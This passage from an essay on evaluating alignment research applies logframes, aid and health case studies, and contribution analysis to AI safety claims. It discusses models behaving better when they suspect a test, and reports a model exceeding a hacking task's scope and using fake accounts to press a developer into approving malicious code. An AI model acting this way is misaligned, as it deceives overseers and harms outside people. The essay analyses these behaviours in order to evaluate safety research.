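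Anthropic does not know how the effect works. It points out that the model need not be deceiving anyone, since suspecting a test might remind it of its ethical principles. Even if the model's motives are good, its scores will overstate how well it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The untested part of L1 is whether the misbehaviour would show up in real use. Anthropic lists this as an open problem and says it needs to see the model acting normally in fully realistic, high-stakes settings.

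L2 is true of Anthropic, which used the method in its own assessment and recommends that examining a model's internals become a standard part of testing before release. This is less impressive because the people who developed the method work there, which puts adoption almost within their sphere of control. An outside team would first have to persuade a developer to grant access to the model's internals. In the system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic again lists evaluation awareness among the things it investigated. That is evidence that Anthropic is still concerned about the problem, but it doesn't show that Anthropic still uses steering.

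The evidence at L3 is thin. Anthropic concludes from the steering work that more realistic tests are needed, but does not mention a training run or release that the findings changed. The closest example concerns a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a passage from its system card in which Anthropic declines to publish full results from tests involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime. The model had often remarked that it was being tested, and the company no longer trusted the results to represent how it would behave in a real situation. Giving up a potentially flattering score is a real change in practice, but only in reporting. It would count towards L3 if somebody then delayed a release or restricted a model because the evidence was missing.

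The steering results may also have supported the release of Sonnet 4.5 by showing that the model did no worse than its predecessors even with its awareness suppressed. A test that confirms a decision can be valuable, provided a bad result would have changed the decision. An evaluator could ask Anthropic what result would have made it delay the release. If nobody had thought about that beforehand, the link is weak.

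There is no public evidence for L4, and there could hardly be any while L3 is in doubt. If a developer trains the model on the same scenarios in which steering exposed its bad behavior, the model might behave well in those scenarios, with or without steering, but no better elsewhere. Useful evidence would come from scenarios the developer had kept out of training, or from records of real use.

L5 differs from the other links because it is about what would have happened without the research. As written, it is too strict. If other safeguards would have stopped the harm nine times out of ten, the method still deserves credit for the tenth. Public evidence bears on one part of L5, and it somewhat weakens the case that steering made a difference. Apollo doubted the tests without using steering, and Anthropic's distrust of the Haiku results began with remarks the model made in plain text, so people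 would have worried about these tests anyway. Steering added evidence that awareness *causes* some of the good behaviour, and a way to look for awareness that the model doesn't mention. Whether that would prevent a catastrophe that nothing else would have prevented is open to argument.

### Causes that do not lie in a line

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that demanding a direct link from a researcher's work to a particular failure wrongly assumes that accidents start from a single root cause and follow a linear chain of events. Accidents in complex systems usually have many contributing causes, some of which feed back on each other. Their examples include safety culture (the attitudes of the people who build a system), the cost of adding a safety feature, the resources of the safety team, and competitive pressure to cut corners. An evaluator who accepted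 only linear causal chains would give no credit for improving any of these.

This is a good objection to a straight chain, but a logic model does not have to be one. It can include safety culture as a cause of the assumptions. L3 assumes that whoever decides about a release will believe the findings and accept a delay, which is much more likely at a company where people have delayed releases before. A project that improves the culture therefore has an arrow to that assumption, and perhaps another to the assumption that staff will act on a monitor's alarms. The model can also include feedback, since publishing the Sonnet 4.5 results might lead developers to build more realistic tests, which would change what L1 adds the following year.

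An evaluator who includes a diffuse cause should describe it in some detail, because almost any project can claim to improve safety culture. She should ask whose attitudes will change, what those people will then do differently, and by when. For a release decision, she could look at how often a safety finding has delayed a launch, and whether staff who raise concerns get an answer. If none of this changes in three years, she should remove the arrow from the model.

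Some alignment researchers go further and argue that nobody can write a theory of change for a fundamental discovery before making it. Newton, for example, could not have listed the uses of mechanics in advance. For such work, it is more honest to write down the first link or two and leave the rest blank than to invent the remaining links up to 2035. The funder is then paying for a chance of learning something important, and can judge the project by whether the researchers learn anything.

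Unlike the standard logframe, Hendrycks and Mazeika's x-risk sheet, the questionnaire described in the first section, has room for diffuse effects and for the balance between safety and general capabilities. But it dates from 2022 and is now mostly of historical interest. It leaves out who has to adopt the work, what would show that they had, and what would have happened otherwise. In the example, it covers L1 and the final harm but omits most of the steps between them.

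The theory-of-change entries in Arb Research's review are much shorter. They make agendas easy to compare, and the staff estimates next to them help readers judge what one more project would add. However, the entries do not break the theory into links or attach indicators to it, so a reader can learn what people hope chain-of-thought monitoring will achieve but not which steps have already happened. Either form would make a good first draft of a logic model.

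### How logframes go wrong

Aid workers have half a century of experience with funders who require everybody to fill in the same table, the logical framework. *Evaluating the "Logical Framework Approach"* (Gasper, 1999) names three kinds of failure: the logic-less frame, the lack-frame and the lock-frame.

A *logic-less frame* has something in every box but no working connection between the boxes. This often happens when people design the project first and fill in the table at the last minute to get funding. Gasper quotes a complaint that people dwell on the boxes and neglect the linkages. An alignment version might have "published three papers" in one row and "AI developers are safer" in the next. The remedy is to draw the chain before opening the table and to write a "because" for every link. Gasper also suggests moving the assumptions column to the front, since people are tired when they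 reach it last, but he thinks assigning a motivated group to check the assumptions helps more.

A *lack-frame* leaves out something vital. The table has places only for the intended results and the route to them, so side effects tend to be left out, even harmful ones that everybody expects. The monitor's table, for example, has nowhere to record that a developer might feel reassured enough to give its agents more access. The simplest remedy is to add a row for unwanted effects and make somebody responsible for filling it in. The University of Warwick's *Logical Framework (Logframe)*, a guide for research projects, also relays advice to combine the logframe with other methods in complicated situations. One such method is social network analysis, which maps who deals with whom and could help show which of a developer's staff would have to hear about a result.

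A *lock-frame* is a logframe that people are afraid to change. Bakewell and Garbutt describe an organisation in Central America whose plan included a new building for a small business. The organisation felt bound to put up the building even after the business proved to be losing money, and eventually had to beg its funder for permission to postpone. Teskey is baffled by such stories and insists that a logframe can always be changed. One donor's representative told Bakewell and Garbutt much the same thing, but also said that a well-designed logframe would not need changing.

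Their review drew on questionnaires from 18 organisations, some follow-up interviews and earlier studies. The sample is small, with only one or two people from each organisation, but they promised anonymity, and the answers are franker than official guidance tends to be. Most organisations used the logframe to plan and then put it aside once work began. Some translated their real plans into a logframe for the donor and carried on as before. One spent two years producing a logframe for a water project. Consulting more people could make a logframe harder to revise, because nobody wanted to reopen an agreement that had taken so long to reach.

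They also found that people took the assumptions column least seriously. This is partly because a frank list of risks might put a donor off. Alignment researchers who apply for grants have the same incentive, so a funder who wants honest assumptions will have to avoid punishing applicants for them. The funder could score proposals partly on whether applicants identify the weakest link in their own causal chain. In aid and medicine, people have often discovered that link only after a plausible chain failed.

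Bakewell and Garbutt's remedy for the lock-frame is to agree on the first step and the goal, and to treat the route between them as a guess. The project reviews the guess after each stage and changes direction if necessary, and the funder penalizes people only for failing to learn. They admit that the idea was untried and that donors under pressure to justify their budgets might not accept it. The approach suits research better than construction, because a research team that already knew its route would have little left to find out. But a team that can rewrite its theory at any time can also rewrite it to match whatever happened, so the evaluator should keep every version, with its date and the reason for each change. If the steering team predicted in 2025 that its findings would change a release decision, and now says the aim was always to change how companies report their tests, the old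 version will show that the aim changed.

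## Finding the weakest links: lessons from aid and public health

An evaluator rarely has time to check every link in a chain properly, and may be tempted to start with the links that have the most evidence. These are usually the early ones, because project staff keep records of what they built and who turned up. In the three failures described here, most of the early links held, and people had good evidence that they did. Each chain broke at a later step that the planners had taken for granted or inferred from a correlation. In a fourth case, insecticide-treated bed nets, every link held and the nets reduced deaths.

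### Teaching mothers in Bangladesh

In the mid-1990s, malnutrition affected close to 70% of children under five in Bangladesh. The government, with support from the World Bank, started the Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project. It employed local women to weigh children under two every month, advise mothers on feeding, and give extra food to malnourished children and pregnant women. The planners believed that bad feeding habits caused malnutrition at least as much as poverty did, so they focused the project on advice. They aimed to cut severe malnutrition by 40% and moderate malnutrition by 25%.

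The economist Howard White led the evaluation, which appeared in the World Bank's *Maintaining Momentum to 2015?* (2005). Nobody had set up a randomised comparison, so his team worked with surveys that others had carried out. To get a comparison group, they used propensity score matching, which means picking out children elsewhere in the country whose recorded circumstances resembled those of children in the project areas. This is weaker than a trial, because the two groups may still differ in ways nobody recorded. But the surveys covered the whole chain:

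| Step | What the evaluators found |
|---|---|
| Mothers bring their children to be weighed | 88% of children came regularly |
| Mothers get advice | Over a third of those whose children were receiving extra food had never discussed nutrition with project staff or sat in a meeting about it |
| Mothers learn from it | 63% said a newborn should have the first milk, against 52% in comparison areas |
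| Mothers act on it | For every practice, fewer mothers did it than knew about it, and the gap was about as wide as in comparison areas |
| Children are better nourished | The project cut malnutrition by 5% at most |

More than two-thirds of the children who qualified for the extra food did not get it, and only about a quarter of those enrolled stayed for the recommended three months. Pregnant women in the project gained roughly one extra kilogram over six months. The evaluators estimated that this raised birth weight by between 20 and 80 grams, though the gain was much larger for babies of badly nourished mothers.

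White distinguishes a missing link, where the design omits a necessary step, from a weak link, where the project attempts the step with little success. He found two missing links. The first was that food for pregnant women came too late, because a mother's weight before pregnancy matters more than what she gains during it. The second, which has become famous, was that the project advised mothers, but men do the shopping in rural Bangladesh. Only 17% of married women in male-headed households decided on daily purchases, and the figure was 10% among women who lived with their mother-in-law.

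White's later account of the project is simpler than his own evaluation. In the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why It Matters That Donors Evaluate Their Work*, he says that the project focused on the wrong people, and the article reports no difference in malnutrition between participants and others. His evaluation found a small effect halfway through the project, about a tenth of a standard deviation, which had shrunk and mostly lost statistical significance by the end. Two-thirds of women decided by themselves what to cook. When mothers didn't follow advice they knew, the main reasons were lack of money and time, which advising their husbands might not have fixed. *Assessing interventions to improve child nutrition* (White and Masset, 2007) also emphasises that both the advice and the food often failed to reach the intended people. Nobody tested whether advising husbands and mothers-in-law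 would have worked better. The project clearly left out people it needed, but that probably explains only part of the disappointing result.

Nutrition was also improving without the project. Rice harvests grew quickly in the late 1990s, incomes rose, and the real price of rice fell, so children in the comparison areas caught up. The evaluators estimated that by the end the project was spending about $4,100 for each life saved. In their simulation, giving families rice would have cost about $2,200 per life saved.

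Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie made the case well known in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012) by contrasting it with an earlier project in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, which had served as a model for Bangladesh. They think the Tamil Nadu project worked because it taught the person who obtains the food, shares it out, and puts the child's interests first, so "teach mothers" was the wrong description of its success. That person was the mother in Tamil Nadu, but often wasn't in Bangladesh. The two projects differed in other ways, so the comparison can't prove that this difference was decisive. Still, describing people by what they control instead of by their title takes no extra effort, and it would have led planners to ask whether mothers controlled the food before the project started.

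### Clean water, latrines and soap

Children who grow up without clean water or a decent toilet tend to be shorter than other children. Before 2018 many researchers thought that better water, sanitation and hygiene, known as WASH, would help children grow. Cumming and Cairncross (2016), in *Can water, sanitation and hygiene help eliminate stunting?*, concluded from the evidence then available that poor WASH conditions significantly harm growth. In the proposed chain, families would use the new latrines, soap and chlorine, so fewer germs from faeces would reach young children. The children would then have fewer gut infections, including those without symptoms that inflame the gut and stop it absorbing food, and would grow taller.

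Three large trials tested this by randomly assigning groups of neighbouring households, or whole villages, to different packages. Luby, Rahman and colleagues (2018) reported the Bangladesh trial in *Effects of water quality, sanitation, handwashing, and nutritional interventions on diarrhoea*. Null, Stewart and colleagues (2018) reported the Kenyan trial in a companion paper, *Effects of water quality, sanitation, handwashing, and nutritional interventions on diarrhoea*. Humphrey, Mbuya and colleagues (2019) reported the Zimbabwean trial, called SHINE, in *Independent and combined effects of improved water, sanitation, and hygiene*. Each trial also tested better feeding, with and without WASH. Growth is reported in standard deviations of length for age.

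| | Bangladesh | Kenya | Zimbabwe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant women enrolled | 5,551 | 8,246 | 5,280 |
| Use of the WASH package | Over 75% on every main measure | Under 25% for handwashing and for water treatment by the second year | 84% had a handwashing station with water and soap, against 2% without the package |
| Children with diarrhoea in the past week | 3.9% with the full WASH package, 5.7% without | No reduction | No reduction |
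| Effect of WASH on growth | None found | None found | None found |
| Effect of better feeding on growth | +0.25 | +0.13 | +0.16 |

The programmes in Kenya, Zimbabwe and Bangladesh all failed to improve children's growth, but they failed at different steps. In Kenya, many families stopped using the soap and chlorine, so part of the problem came at an early step. In Zimbabwe, families used what they were given, and in Bangladesh the children even had less diarrhoea, but growth did not improve in either country.

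Experts convened by the World Health Organization and the Gates Foundation concluded that the packages had changed people's behaviour but had probably not kept enough germs away from children. *The implications of three major new trials* (Cumming, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) cites measurements of the bacterium *E. coli*, a sign of faecal contamination. In one Bangladesh study, families with the full package were 62% less likely to have *E. coli* in their stored water, but there was no improvement on children's hands, in the soil, on flies or in food. A later study found somewhat cleaner food. In Kenya, chlorine made the stored water cleaner, but nothing made the children's hands cleaner, so children could still swallow germs from their hands.

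On this reading, the interventions were too weak. Pickering, Null and colleagues (2019), in *The WASH Benefits and SHINE trials*, add that staff visited families six times a month in Bangladesh but only monthly in the other two countries, which may be why only Bangladesh had less diarrhoea. They also report that children in the WASH groups typically carried gut germs at ten times the rate found in rich countries, and they recommend developing "radically more effective" measures. Cumming and colleagues support calls for "transformative WASH", but admit that nobody has clearly defined or evaluated it.

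Another possible explanation, which Luby and colleagues also mention, is that germs from faeces never did much to stunt growth in these places. Pickering and colleagues found that, in the comparison groups of the three trials, children with poor sanitation at the start were more likely to be stunted. But giving families better sanitation didn't make children taller, so the older correlation may reflect something else about those households, such as poverty that the surveys didn't capture.

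The trials can't settle this, and a little arithmetic shows why diarrhoea was never going to settle it either. Humphrey and colleagues cite an estimate that eliminating *all* diarrhoea in the first two years of life would raise length for age by 0.13 standard deviations. The best single measures in Bangladesh cut diarrhoea by about 40%, so the expected gain through that route was roughly

0.4 × 0.13 ≈ 0.05 standard deviations.

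The researchers designed the trial to detect a gain of 0.15. They would have needed a much bigger effect through the silent infections to detect any gain. Reducing diarrhoea was therefore weak evidence that growth would improve, even if every step in the theory was right.

People who favour a more intensive programme should say in advance how much cleaner a child's surroundings must become before growth improves. Otherwise they can blame any failure on the programme being too small. If a programme reaches that level and growth still doesn't improve, that is strong evidence against the theory.

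### Heart drugs that removed the warning sign

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the damaged lower chambers. Patients with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed the extra beats very well, and many prescribed them on the reasonable theory that fewer extra beats would mean fewer fatal rhythm disturbances. Some thought it would be unethical to give such patients a placebo.

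The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, funded by the US National Institutes of Health, began enrolling patients in 1987. Doctors first tried the drugs on every patient. Only those whose extra heartbeats were suppressed entered the main comparison, which randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo. This design was unusually favorable to the theory, because the first link, from taking the drug to having fewer extra beats, held for practically everyone in the comparison.

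In April 1989 the organisers stopped the part of the trial that tested two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). Most of the excess deaths came from disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

The researchers also tested a third drug, moricizine, and stopped that trial too, which suggests that the problem was not limited to those two drugs. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients taking moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who were not taking it. Beta-blockers, an older kind of heart drug, save lives after a heart attack even though they are not especially good at suppressing extra beats. The extra beats seem to have been mostly a sign of a damaged heart. The newer drugs suppressed them without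 repairing the damage, and altered the heart's electrical signals in a way that could set off a more dangerous rhythm.

### When a marker can stand in for the outcome

Doctors call a measurement like the extra beats a *surrogate endpoint* when they use it in place of the outcome patients care about. Surrogates save time because a trial can measure blood pressure in weeks, whereas counting strokes may take years. But a surrogate has to do more than predict the outcome.

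The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test in 1989. Let *Z* be the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *T* the true outcome. The treatment has to change *S*, *S* has to predict *T*, and

P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*).

The equation means that once you know a patient's surrogate, knowing their treatment doesn't help you predict the outcome any better. All of the treatment's effect has to pass through the surrogate. The heart drugs met the other two conditions, since they suppressed the extra beats and the extra beats did predict death. But they failed this one badly, as a patient with few extra beats because of flecainide was in much more danger than one who had few to begin with.

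Hardly any surrogate passes the test perfectly, and a single trial can't prove that one has, because something unmeasured may affect both the surrogate and the outcome. So statisticians also compare treatments across many trials to see whether those that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Blood pressure does fairly well by this standard. Several kinds of drug lower it by different means, and larger reductions generally go with fewer strokes. But a new drug could lower blood pressure and also do some unrelated harm, so a surrogate that works for the old drugs will probably, but not certainly, work for the new one.

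Doctors could trust blood pressure as a surrogate for stroke risk only after researchers had recorded many strokes. This is a problem for alignment research, which often uses a test score as a surrogate for catastrophic risk but has no past catastrophes to compare it with.

The WASH trials give a small warning of the same kind, because height is partly a marker of a child's health. In Bangladesh, children who received both WASH and better feeding gained less height than those who received better feeding alone (0.13 standard deviations against 0.25), but fewer of them died (2.9% against 3.8%, with 4.7% in the comparison group). Ranking the two packages by height therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by deaths. However, Luby and colleagues had not made deaths a main outcome, and the differences between the two feeding groups could easily be chance.

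### Why bed nets worked

In much of Africa, malaria mosquitoes bite indoors late at night. If a child sleeps under an insecticide-treated net, fewer mosquitoes should bite her, so she should catch malaria less often and be less likely to die. This chain has about as many steps as the others, and some of them look fragile. For example, parents could leave the net in its packet or use it for fishing.

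Five large trials in the 1990s, in Burkina Faso, The Gambia, Ghana and Kenya, randomly assigned whole communities to receive treated nets (or, in Burkina Faso, treated curtains) and counted child deaths from all causes. A Cochrane review by Pryce, Richardson and Lengeler (2018) combined the trials and found that children in communities with treated nets had roughly 45% fewer bouts of the most dangerous kind of malaria than children without nets, and 17% fewer deaths from any cause. The nets saved about 5.6 lives a year for every thousand children protected. The effect shrinks along the chain from malaria to deaths because children also die of other things, but malaria killed so many that the effect on deaths was still large.

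This chain held where the others broke partly because the person who put the child to bed could usually hang the net without anyone else having to change what they bought. The dose was also strong. The insecticide killed mosquitoes as well as keeping them off, which in western Kenya protected neighbours who had no net. Finally, the net acted on a cause of death, malaria infection, whereas extra heartbeats were mainly a sign that something else was wrong.

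Some scientists worried that the gain might not last. Children build up some immunity by surviving malaria, so protecting them early might only postpone their deaths. Researchers went back to communities in Burkina Faso, Ghana and Kenya several years later and found no sign of this. They could check because they could count how many of the children were still alive.

The nets are also less effective where mosquitoes bite outdoors or in the early evening, and mosquitoes in many places have since become resistant to the usual insecticide. In 2023 the World Health Organization recommended nets with a second active ingredient for areas with resistant mosquitoes. An intervention that worked in 1995 can therefore become less effective even if people keep carrying it out the same way.

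### Four kinds of failure, and where to look for them

These cases suggest four ways a chain can fail after a good start. An intervention may target someone who doesn't control the result. It may have the right kind of effect, but too little of it. It may improve a marker that doesn't affect the outcome. Or it may rely on something that worked in a different context. Each failure fits among the five links from Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which researchers weakened the model's awareness of being tested and saw more misbehaviour.

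| Failure | Link most exposed to it | Question for the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong actor | **L3:** findings change a training or release decision | Who can delay the release, and what would make that person do it? |
| Too weak a dose | **L2:** developers use the method | How many of the models and decisions that matter does it cover, and how many would be enough? |
| A marker that does not carry the effect | **L4:** the system becomes safer, not merely better at passing | Of two models with the same score, is the one trained to pass the test as safe as the other? |
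| A context that does not transfer | **L1:** the method reveals misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss | What was true in the test that may not be true in real use? |

At L3, the interpretability researchers are in a similar position to the Bangladeshi mothers. They have learned something important, but somebody else may decide what the company does about it. Authority isn't the only possible obstacle, though. The mothers' main obstacles were money and time, and a manager with full authority to delay a release may also know the right thing to do but have a deadline to meet. An evaluator should ask what that manager would lose by delaying.

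Good evidence doesn't guarantee the right decision. *What works and what really works* describes, for example, how the Indian government persistently sidelined the Tamil Nadu nutrition project in favour of a much less cost-effective national scheme.

Evaluators can easily miss a weak dose at L2 if they ask only whether the developer uses the method. A developer might use steering on one model, just before release, with a few dozen scenarios. By then its staff may have been running earlier versions internally for months, and other developers may not use the method at all. As with the clean water in Bangladesh, the method could work perfectly on one route while the harm arrives by another. The evaluator should ask the researchers how much coverage they think would be enough before checking how much there is.

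The question at L4 restates Prentice's equation in plain words. Suppose two models each misbehave in 1% of test scenarios, but only the first was trained on scenarios like those in the test. If the first is more dangerous in real use, the score doesn't capture everything the training did, much as a quiet heart trace didn't capture everything flecainide did.

Williams (2018) argues in *External Validity and Policy Adaptation* that context matters at every link. He recommends checking which assumptions in a policy's theory of change would not hold in a new setting. L1 is especially vulnerable to a change of setting because test scenarios differ so much from real use.

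Even a small change of setting can matter. Luby and colleagues tested the same chlorine tablets and water containers in nearby communities, in a study that began in late 2011, several months before the large trial. They found that reported diarrhoea fell by 36%. In the large trial it fell by about 11%, which could have been chance. Diarrhoea had been nearly twice as common in the earlier study, so there was more of it to prevent. Likewise, someone who hears that a test exposed misbehaviour in last year's model should ask how this year's model differs.

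L5 assumes that no other safeguard would have prevented the harm. A similar assumption failed in Bangladesh, where the rice harvest improved children's nutrition in places the project never reached, so the project added less than its planners had hoped. Similarly, a useful new test could add little if a developer's monitoring and access limits improve quickly.

An evaluator can investigate some of these failures early. A week of asking who does the shopping would have revealed the problem with advising only mothers, and swabs of children's hands showed early signs of trouble with the WASH packages. But people found out that the chains had failed by measuring the children and counting the deaths. The heart drugs are the most worrying example because every measurement except deaths looked excellent, so doctors who checked only the heart traces would have reported a success and kept prescribing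 the drugs.

Alignment researchers have no count of deaths to check their results against, so a failure of that kind at L4 could go unnoticed until it was too late. They can test models on unfamiliar tasks and look for misbehaviour in real use. This is a much better check than repeating the original test, but the result is still only a marker.

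## Testing the claim with contribution analysis

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, assessed the catastrophic risks from the company's own models and concluded, among other things, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed that part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was also that the risk was low. But they thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

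Evaluators of alignment research should care more about why these models were safe than about the verdict itself. Developers get many of their training methods from alignment research, so if the training kept the models safe, the research deserves some of the credit. If the models simply couldn't do enough harm, they would have been about as safe without the research, and they will become more dangerous as they improve. Contribution analysis is meant for disputes like this one, where a result has several possible causes and there is no comparison group.

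### The six steps

Mayne's steps, as Nielsen and Lemire list them, are roughly these:

1. Set out the cause-and-effect question.
2. Build the theory of change, including what each link assumes.
3. Gather the evidence that already exists.
4. Assemble the contribution claim, along with the challenges to it.
5. Look for more evidence.
6. Revise the claim.

The evaluator can then repeat the process from step 4. Mayne says steps 5 and 6 are meant to "strengthen" the claim. The word is unfortunate, because new evidence may weaken a claim, and someone who sets out to strengthen it will tend to look where they expect to find support.

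Mayne also gave criteria for deciding when the claim is good enough. *Contribution Analysis Applied* (Dybdal, Nielsen and Lemire, 2011) lists five. The theory of change must be plausible, the programme must have been carried out as planned, and evidence must confirm the theory's key elements. The evaluator must also account for other influences and disprove the alternative explanations. A competent team with a sensible plan can often meet the first two criteria without having had any effect. Most of the difficulty is in disproving the alternative explanations, because an evaluator can usually only make them less likely.

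In the Anthropic case, the question for step 1 could be whether alignment training helped make the catastrophic risk from the July 2026 models low. That risk level is an estimate, not an observed event, so an evaluator has to begin with observations, such as what the models could do in tests and how they behaved.

In the theory of change for step 2, researchers develop a training method and Anthropic trains its models with it. The models become less inclined to do harm, even when they have the means and nobody seems to be watching, so they make fewer harmful attempts and the risk falls.

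The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group recommends that evaluators work out how a change happened before they consider the programme's role in it. Here that means asking why the risk was low before asking what the training did. Anthropic makes three main claims: the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do serious harm unnoticed), serious misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is unlikely or would do little harm, and other safeguards would probably limit the damage if a model were misaligned. Alignment training matters mostly to the second claim, whereas Jurkovic and colleagues give the most weight to limited capability.

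Anthropic also considers its safeguards "likely" to prevent known misalignment from causing a catastrophe, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent one in the worst case, where a model is broadly misaligned and no one has noticed.

### Laying out the evidence

The evaluators Thomas Delahais and Jacques Toulemonde proposed collecting the evidence for step 3 in an *evidence analysis table*. Each row records one piece of evidence about one link, where it came from, whether it confirms or refutes the link, and how strong it is. The table makes unfavorable evidence harder to hide and lets readers see when several pieces of evidence about a link all come from the project's own staff.

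The first of three groups of findings on the Anthropic case concerns what the models could do. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5, one of the main models in the assessment, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it made poor choices about what to measure on an open-ended research task. But it solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved, and the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on its abilities.

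There is also evidence of bad behaviour from a hacking challenge in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left the internet connected, and the usual safeguards against cyber misuse were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about why. The improvement could come from better training or from the newer models' awareness that they were being tested.

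Finally, Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its assessment. These led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An evidence table for the case might start like this, though another evaluator could reasonably rate the strengths differently:

| Explanation for the low risk | Evidence | Supports it? | Strength |
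|---|---|---|---|
| The models were not capable enough | METR: Mythos 5 probably could not automate a research project lasting weeks | Yes | Medium, because the tests found no upper limit |
| Training made the models less inclined to do harm | Anthropic: Mythos 5 exceeded the task's scope in 9 of 43 runs | No | Medium, because this was a hacking task with safeguards off |
| Training made the models less inclined to do harm | XenoSpectrum: newer models behaved better | Yes | Weak until someone rules out evaluation awareness |
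| Safeguards would have stopped them | Jurkovic and colleagues: unpublished examples show weaker monitoring | No | Medium, but outsiders cannot check it |

Limited capability looks like the best explanation here, though partly because the others look weak. Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. If those methods would have produced a reassuring result whether or not the risk was higher, that result deserves little weight. The next section shows how to quantify this.

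### Looking for rival explanations

An evidence table is less useful if it omits plausible explanations, and people who work on a programme tend to think of their own explanation first. Sebastian Lemire and colleagues designed the *Relevant Explanation Finder* to make evaluators look for others. It is a table with a row for each influence that might account for the result. The evaluator records what kind of rival explanation it is and at what level it operates, from individuals to institutions. She then rates the influence on several scales, including how closely the observed results match what it would produce and how consistently it matters across places and outcomes.

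A *direct rival* is something that produced the result instead of the programme. A *commingled rival* produced it together with the programme. An *implementation rival* is the way people carried out the programme, as opposed to its content. For example, a tutoring scheme might work because the tutors were unusually kind, not because of the method they had learned.

*Community health workers' involvement in mother–child care* (Tougri, Compaoré and colleagues, 2023) used the finder in Kaya, a health district in Burkina Faso. A project there had trained 72 local women to visit new mothers at home and encourage them to go to a clinic for check-ups. Between 2011 and 2015, the share of mothers who had a check-up within a week of giving birth rose from 29% to 80%, and the share who had one within six weeks from 19% to 50%.

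The researchers listed 17 influences. Three of them were other programmes or other parts of the same project: better care at the clinics, payments to clinics according to their performance, and food for women who kept their appointments. They rated the food "high" on certainty and "medium" on everything else, and concluded that the home visits had contributed to the increase. This is plausible, but the food could raise attendance a good deal by itself, and the ratings don't measure how much of the increase would have happened without the visits.

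The finder also left gaps. Filling in its table doesn't guarantee that anyone has looked for the explanations that would weaken the programme's claim. The project had chosen its 12 clinics partly because few mothers were coming for check-ups, and unusually low figures tend to recover even if nobody does anything. The table has no row for this effect, which is called regression to the mean. It's unlikely to explain the whole jump from 29% to 80%, but it could explain some of it, and records from the district's other 48 clinics might have shown how much. Six of the 17 rows are labelled "primary rival", including trust between the health workers and the mothers, which isn't a rival because the programme was supposed to work through that trust.

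For the Anthropic case, a useful version of the table would add what an evaluator should expect to see if each rival were the real explanation:

| Rival to "alignment training kept the risk low" | Kind | What to expect if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Limited capability | Direct | Models misbehave in small ways that are within their reach, and the risk rises with each more capable model |
| Evaluation awareness | Direct, for good test results | Models behave worse in real use, or in tests they do not recognise |
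| Monitoring and limits on access | Commingled | Logs contain harmful attempts that staff or software stopped |
| Careful staff, not the method | Implementation | Other developers use the same training method with less attention and get worse models |

Evaluation awareness could explain a model's good test results in place of alignment training, but it could not explain low risk, because recognising a test can't make a model safe. An evaluator who confuses test results with risk might discount a test because the model recognised it, and then treat that recognition as evidence that the model is dangerous, when it is only evidence that the test was uninformative.

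### Telling limited capability from good training

Limited capability makes harmful attempts fail, and good training makes models less likely to attempt them, so an evaluator should count attempts separately from successes. But a model that expects to fail may not try, so the evaluator should also look at small harms the model could certainly commit, such as faking a test result or using a password without permission. If the model behaves well in those cases, limited capability can't be the reason.

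The best test would compare two versions of the same model, one with the alignment training and one without, on tasks that neither can distinguish from real work. If the version without the training fakes results in 20% of tasks and the other in 1%, the training reduces faking. If both fake results about equally often, limited capability becomes a much better explanation for why nothing worse has happened.

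The hacking incident was an unplanned test of this kind. The training did not stop Mythos 5 from opening fake accounts, which was well within its abilities. But the institute had given the model a hacking task, which may have made hacking something else seem like a natural next step. The result is weaker evidence of how a model would behave when asked to tidy up a spreadsheet.

Even a clear result on small harms would not establish whether the agenda reduces catastrophic risk. A model that never fakes a test result might still behave differently when it has a real opportunity to escape human control, and nobody can safely test this by giving it one. Cotra (2026) similarly argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when companies publish scores on alignment tests, it is hard to know whether training simply taught the models to game the tests.

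Limited capability and good training can also both explain a low risk, just as Toronto and Zurich each published a sufficient fix. Suppose a model without alignment training has a 10% chance of attempting something catastrophic in a given year, and the training reduces this to 1%. If one attempt in 100,000 would succeed, the training lowers the risk from one in a million to one in ten million. Hardly anyone would notice the difference, and it would be fair to attribute the low risk to limited capability. Now suppose one attempt in 100 by the next model would succeed. The same training then lowers the risk from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. The training divides the risk by ten in both cases, but the absolute reduction is a thousand times larger for the more capable model.

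These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that the training works equally well on the more capable model, which a critic would question. Still, it shows how the research could be useful even if limited capability kept the risk low in July 2026. That low risk would be poor evidence that the research worked, but a funder might reasonably pay for the research because of what later models will be able to do.

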